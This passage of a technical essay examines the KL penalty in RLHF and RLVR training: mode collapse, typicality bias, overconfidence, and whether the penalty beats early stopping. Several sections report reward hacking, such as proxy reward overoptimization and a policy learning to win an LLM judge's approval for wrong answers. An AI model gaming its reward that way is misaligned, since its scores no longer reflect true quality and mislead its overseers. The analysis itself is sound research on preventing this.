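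Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that emotional words have more variable rewards and that training avoids the risk. The example with equal average rewards showed that the penalised objective doesn't avoid this kind of risk. A reward model fitted to the judgements of people who disagree might still give neutral text a higher average score, but the cause would then be the reward rather than the penalty.

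The study supports the narrower finding that summaries became more neutral after RLHF. Three annotators compared 50 pairs and rated emotional expression at 2.1 on average for the RLHF summaries and 3.4 for the supervised model's. The evidence that the penalty caused this is weak, since the study reports no repeated runs or error bars. Sentiment is also different from hedging, which expresses uncertainty, as in "The meeting may be on Tuesday."

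No published study appears to have isolated the effect of β on hedging words. To do so, researchers would have to train several models with the same reward and different values of β, then count the hedging expressions in each model's text and in the reference model's text.

### Keeping every answer possible

Mode collapse occurs when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few answers, even though others are just as good. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents it, because the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could give. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimal policy is itself collapsed under common settings.

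The two results are compatible, because a nonzero probability can be negligible. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other, which would never appear in practice. A reward model could easily score two answers 0.1 apart even if people consider them equally good.

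If the answer with the higher reward is also the rarer one, β determines which answer dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model made an answer with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times as likely as an answer with a reward of 1. The optimal policy makes the two equally likely when β = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policies preferred the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.1.

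In RLVR, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as collapse if those proportions are lopsided, for example if the reference model writes one correct solution 1,000 times as often as another. By their standard, a policy has to give all good answers a high probability, not just preserve the reference model's variety. The penalty preserves any concentration already in the reference model but doesn't add to it.

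To get equal probabilities, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward of each response y that scores above a chosen threshold to

R(z) + β log [ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

where z is the response above the threshold that the reference model considers most likely. The added term cancels the reference model's preferences among these responses, so the optimal policy gives each of them the same probability as z. They tested the method on creative prompts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The best version gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.88 for ordinary RLOO. A second measure, based on differences in meaning, was almost the same for both (0.193 and 0.192) and lower than before training (0.220).

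### When raters prefer familiar text

Human raters may give higher rewards to responses that are already likely under the reference model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to prefer such responses even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits the same work with identifying this tendency, known as typicality bias, as a root cause of mode collapse.

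We can model the bias by writing the reward as quality plus α log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the bias. This sharpens the reference distribution, as in Tomihari and Sato's case, where the reward was log π_ref alone. For two responses of equal quality, the optimal policy raises the ratio of their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 177,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Even a perfectly fitted reward model would have this effect, because the bias is in the preferences. The penalty limits the effect, since without it the optimal policy would produce only the most familiar of the equally good responses.

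Even when people's preferences are divided, the optimal policy can also give the same answer almost every time. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for A is higher by log 1.5, or 0.405. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β = 1, the optimal policy writes A 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. At β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. If β = 1 but the reference model writes B 90% of the time, the optimal policy writes A only 14% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the KL term can pass on the reference model's bias in this way, and uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the policy gives one answer 100% of the time and the other 0%.

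Tuned models often give less varied answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that answers can also be more varied than the human data they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

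A model that gives narrow answers may still contain information about the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to describe a distribution of opinions works better than sampling its answers one at a time. Zhang and colleagues apply this in Verbalized Sampling, which prompts the model to list possible answers with their probabilities.

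### Collapse that the optimum doesn't explain

Training can also narrow a policy more than the objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With an ordinary KL penalty and β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up writing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the reference model. The optimal policy would have kept the two numbers in their reference proportions.

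Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of collapse to the fact that common answers get larger updates than rare ones. They analyse a single choice in which the policy has one adjustable score per answer. Under exact gradient updates without a penalty, the log-ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

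p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

where p is the answer's current probability and A is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two correct answers have equal rewards, the more common one pulls ahead.

Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of the ratio as exponential. With equal rewards, however, growth slows as the policy becomes more accurate, because A approaches zero for all correct answers. If two correct answers have a ratio of 3 to 1 when the policy is wrong 10% of the time, Sinha and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 20 to 1 by the time the error rate falls to 0.1%. The policy loses considerable variety but is far from total collapse.

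If the reference ratio is also 3 to 1, exact updates with any positive β would eventually restore it. But the pull toward that ratio is proportional to β, so a short training run with a small β may end long before the ratio recovers. Sinha and colleagues likewise say that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. Their method divides each reward by how often the answer appears in the group of samples, so common answers no longer get larger updates.

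A policy that can't represent the tilted distribution may also collapse, concentrating on one likely kind of output and ignoring others. Lambert gives the common view that the KL to the reference encourages this behavior, called "mode seeking". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition applies to policies too restricted to match their target. A sufficiently flexible policy can match a target with several peaks.

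Dymetman demonstrates collapse in a restricted policy that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy can't represent the filtered model.

| β | Where the trained policy puts its probability |
|---|---|
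| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |

The restriction explains only part of this collapse. A restricted policy could still always begin and end with 0 and leave the middle token free. All three resulting sequences would be correct, and the policy would be closer to the reference model than one that always writes 000, so its penalised score would be higher at any positive β. Training did not reach this policy.

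Dymetman also found collapse at small β when the policy had no such restriction. At small β, the early updates favour correctness so strongly that the policy concentrates on a few sequences before it gets near the optimum. In these small experiments, starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so lowering β gradually preserved more variety than starting with a low value.

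### Overconfidence after RLVR

Overconfidence can develop without any KL penalty. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with the KL coefficient set to zero. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its average accuracy on five sets of problems also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4% when the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities. The experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the overconfidence.

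Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues report the ECE and a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Token probabilities | Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Stated confidence | ECE | 0.435 | 0.372 |
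| Stated confidence | Positive calibration error | 0.426 | 0.363 |

Three of the four measures improved. Under the paper's formula, the positive calibration error cannot exceed the ECE, but some reported values do. The researchers may have averaged only over the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the model's overconfidence within those bins grew even though its overall calibration improved.

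Ma and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation leads to overconfidence because its optimal policy puts all probability on a single correct response, but their full proof shows only that such a policy is one of many optimal ones. With a small positive β, the optimum would instead be close to the filtered model.

Varied solutions still wouldn't make the model express doubt about its answers. Different correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually lead to the same final answer, so a policy can vary its solutions and still give the same answer every time. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 solves it 99.995% of the time. High confidence is justified on that problem, but the model may become just as confident on new problems without becoming as accurate.

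Developers publish little evidence of how common this is in widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

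## Does an explicit penalty do more than stopping early?

An explicit KL penalty can produce a different policy from the one a developer would get by training without it and stopping at the same KL. It is less clear whether the policy trained with the penalty is better. In the best-known comparison, the penalty raised the score that training was maximising but not the quality the score was meant to measure.

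Penalised training would reach the tilted distribution if it ran for long enough, but many runs last only a few hundred updates. If a run stops far from its optimum, the location of that optimum may matter little. A developer who wants a policy 10 nats from the reference model could train without the penalty, monitor the KL divergence and keep the checkpoint where it reaches 10 nats.

### When the two are the same

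In one idealised algorithm, stopping early gives exactly the same policies as adding a penalty. Suppose each update maximises η times the mean reward, minus the KL to the previous policy, with no penalty for leaving the original model. This amounts to replacing the reference model after every update, so the tilts accumulate as before, and after n updates the policy is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). Adding an explicit penalty would keep the policy on the same path and determine only where it stops.

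Ordinary policy gradients follow a different path because they give rare responses small updates. The table compares two policies for the drinks example, both with a KL divergence of 0.068 nats from the reference model. The first comes from applying exact gradient updates to one adjustable score per answer, without a penalty, and stopping at that KL. The second is the penalised optimum at β = 1.

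| Policy | Water | Green tea | Green juice | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, stopped early | 42% | 43% | 15% | 1.367 |
| Penalised optimum | 44% | 36% | 20% | 1.380 |

The policy that maximises the penalised score has the highest mean reward of any policy with the same KL, because a policy with a higher mean reward at that KL would also have a higher penalised score. Stopping early can at best match that mean reward at the same KL.

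That is an advantage only if the reward is right. Suppose the reward model overrates green juice, which is really worth 1.5, the same as green tea. The true mean is then 1.291 for the policy that stopped early and 1.280 for the penalised optimum, because the penalised policy exploits the error more efficiently.

### The comparison by Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then used PPO to maximise the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

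The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, which the paper calls overoptimization. The formula d · (a − b log d) fitted the gold scores well, where d is the square root of the KL, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. A larger β made the gold score level off earlier but didn't change it at any given KL, so they described the effect as "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. For this reason they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

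Gao and colleagues also warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings for PPO. Lambert writes in his book that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps. The measurements by Gao and colleagues don't support that claim in their setting.

KL does not determine the gold score in general. Choosing the sample the proxy scored highest out of n from the starting model both improved the gold score and overoptimized at much lower KLs than PPO did. The agreement between runs with different penalties is therefore a finding about those PPO runs, and it might not hold for another algorithm or another β.

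### Same KL, different policy

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, pointed out that the penalised runs must have learned different policies, because identical policies would not have produced a higher proxy score. They were concerned with how a fine-tuned model generalises, which a reward score doesn't measure. In particular, they asked whether the model still predicts text, as if given some extra condition, or becomes something else. The Bayesian account of Korbak and colleagues supports the first possibility, but it applies to an explicit penalty and not to early stopping.

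Hubinger and colleagues didn't argue the point strongly. They thought the evidence most likely meant that explicit and implicit restraint work about equally well, as long as there is some restraint.

The argument that the policies differ is sound, but it doesn't show how they differ. In the drinks example, the extra proxy reward came from moving probability from tea to juice. In a language model, it could come from longer answers, from a few phrases that the proxy scores too high, or from real improvements that the gold model's score doesn't reflect. To find out, researchers would have to compare the policies' texts at matched KL.

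### A low KL with an unlimited reward

A stronger objection applies to both the penalty and early stopping. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can sometimes gain arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, with no gain in true value.

In the theorem, the proxy reward is the true value plus an error. The theorem requires the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses to have a finite mean and a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. It also requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the finished text, as is usual in RLHF.

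The proof raises the probability of a reward above a very high threshold t. Let q be that probability under the reference model and p the new probability. The mean reward then rises by at least about p · t, while the KL is roughly p · log(p/q). Suppose the reference model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, q is one in a billion, and raising the probability to 1% increases the mean reward by about 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, raising it to only 0.001% gives the same increase at a KL of 0.0003 nats.

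If the scores had a light tail instead, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, scoring above 1,000 just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true value has a light tail, the gain in reward brings almost no gain in true value, because a policy this close to the reference model can barely change the average of a light-tailed quantity. This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and value are independent.

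The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A model would have to sample a one-in-a-billion response before it could learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

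They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, which is light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were also approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous.

An automated search for token sequences that Starling rated highly also found none that would let a policy gain much reward for a small increase in KL. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

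Kwa and colleagues also proved that lowering β towards zero raises the true value without limit if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the two aren't independent, since the responses with the largest errors tend to be bad ones.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training on a fixed set of human comparisons. The KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, which grows slowly as the ratio rises. How badly a reward model can mislead a policy depends more on the average ratio, since a high ratio means that the comparisons contain few responses like the policy's. In the example with t = 1,000, the favoured responses become 10 million times as probable, which adds 0.16 nats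 to the KL but 100,000 to the average ratio. The paper proposes penalizing the ratio with a term based on the chi-squared divergence, and proves that this protects against overoptimization in cases where the KL penalty doesn't.

Another approach keeps the policy where the reward model has data, however far that is from the starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that policies trained this way kept improving at KLs where policies trained with a KL penalty of any tested strength had already started to get worse.

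### Larger penalties in RLVR

With verifiable rewards, larger penalties tend to reduce accuracy. When Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics, raising β from 0.05 towards 1 lowered scores both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

The optimum explains this at β = 1 but not at the smaller values. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy solves it 73% of the time at β = 1, 97% at β = 0.3 and almost always at β = 0.1. If accuracy still suffers at 0.1, the penalty must be affecting the path of training, either by slowing it or by penalizing changes that don't affect the reward. The original objection is right that the optimum can be a poor guide to a short run, but the penalty can still matter in that run.

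Removing a small penalty has had different effects in different experiments. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO and found almost no difference. Average accuracy was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it, and average length was 763 and 779 tokens, respectively. *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and found that removing a penalty of 0.01 noticeably reduced accuracy, especially on questions about three-dimensional scenes. A chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient did worse than no penalty on several kinds of question, despite its better theoretical guarantees in the offline setting.

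The best evidence that a penalty can do something early stopping can't comes from a run that used one temporarily. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps and stayed low, and accuracy soon levelled off. A second run set the penalty coefficient β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where it had levelled off in the first run.

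Both runs ended with the same objective, plain reward maximisation, so the benefit came from using the penalty earlier in training. Stopping the first run early would only have given an earlier checkpoint that was no better. Used this way, the penalty is a training aid, much like the advice that Behboudian and colleagues fade out before training ends. However, this is one pair of runs on one model, and a small penalty doesn't always work. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence instead of for correct answers, and found that a penalty of 0.005 slowed the resulting collapse but didn't prevent it.

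### Adding a penalty where early stopping would stop

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, ran what was in effect a direct test against early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and identified the checkpoint that scored highest on the 2024 AIME. After that point, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while the AIME score fell. Because the reward was correct throughout, they attribute the decline to solution patterns that work on the training problems but don't carry over to new ones.

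They then resumed training from the best checkpoint and used it as the reference model.

| β | AIME score after resuming |
|---|---|
| 0 | declined immediately |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | improved briefly at most, then declined |
| 1 | stable, with no real improvement |

The penalty therefore added little to what early stopping had already achieved. The result was similar with K2 and K3 in the loss. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

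Huang, Wu and colleagues also measured the KL in both directions after 100 further steps. Raising β greatly reduced the KL to the reference, but the KL from the reference fell much more slowly. The latter is large when the policy has almost stopped producing some of the reference model's solutions. They conclude that a weak penalty lets the policy collapse onto a few solutions because the KL to the reference is mode-seeking, and that a strong penalty suppresses both good and bad changes.

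The measurements show lost variety, but the explanation doesn't follow from the penalised objective. At that objective's optimum, equally rewarded solutions keep the proportions they had in the reference model. A likelier cause is that training computes the penalty only on text the policy generates. Once the policy has nearly stopped generating a kind of solution, few samples contain it, so the penalty can do little to restore it. The paper's remedy fits this account. It adds a correct response from the reference model to each group of samples, so abandoned solutions keep appearing in training, and it optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference model instead of applying the penalty. With these changes, the AIME score continued to rise.

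### Who keeps the penalty

RLHF recipes generally keep the KL penalty, while many RLVR recipes have dropped it, mainly because their reward is more reliable. Unlike a reward model, a program that checks a final answer is about as accurate on unusual text as on ordinary text. Dymetman warns that without the penalty, the objective no longer depends on the base model, so nothing in it favors preserving that model's other abilities.

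*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, says that the model's developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". They still used the log-ratio in a final stage, which they ran after the reinforcement-learning stages to recover skills lost along the way. In that stage, the training signal for each token is the log of the ratio of an earlier checkpoint's probability to the policy's. This is the per-token KL penalty with the earlier checkpoint as the reference model and no task reward.

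When models are trained to use tools over many turns, the policy's distance from the model that generated the samples causes more trouble than its distance from the model it started from. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularisation, that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The first distance arises because the samples often come from an older version of the policy, and because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GLM-5's training code ignores a token if these two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

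In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to train models that operate a computer through text commands. Lambert, a co-author, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe leaves it out. Many of the collapses had other causes. Ivison and colleagues found that more reliable infrastructure alone could allow training that would have collapsed at 300 steps to run smoothly to 1,000.

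A penalty towards the starting model can still help with stale samples, as it did in the delayed-update runs by Shah and colleagues. A plausible reason is that if the current policy and the older one that generated the samples both stay close to the starting model, they also stay fairly close to each other.

Dropping the KL penalty is riskier when another language model judges the answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as judge. The policy learned to earn reward for wrong answers even though the judge was given the correct ones, and true accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by penalizing the size of the gradient, which discourages policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in the parameters. This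 method also did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. The results therefore support some restraint on training with an imperfect reward more clearly than they support the KL penalty in particular.

### Other restraints on drift

Even with β = 0, several other restraints limit how far the policy moves, so the penalty's effect is hard to isolate. One is the learning rate, which Shah and colleagues set to one millionth. Another is PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round of updates. Gao and colleagues describe clipping as an implicit penalty on the KL from a recent policy. They found that it makes the KL to the starting model grow much more slowly, but couldn't explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

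Clipping limits how much a model changes in each round, but not how much it changes in total. GLM-5's recipe sets the upper limit on the probability ratio at 1.28, so 20 rounds could still make a token about 140 times as probable. A developer who relies on clipping must also decide when to stop training.

Sampling from the current policy also limits how far the model moves, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy already writes. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues showing that, among the policies that solve a new task, training on the policy's own samples tends to find ones close to the original model. Lambert also shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with no KL penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbed over about a million responses while the KL rose at first and then fluctuated.

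Gao and colleagues measured what the penalty adds to reward scores by varying β and comparing policies at equal KL. Comparing the length, variety and hedging of policies' outputs in the same way would show whether the different policies that Hubinger and colleagues inferred differ in ways a reader would notice.
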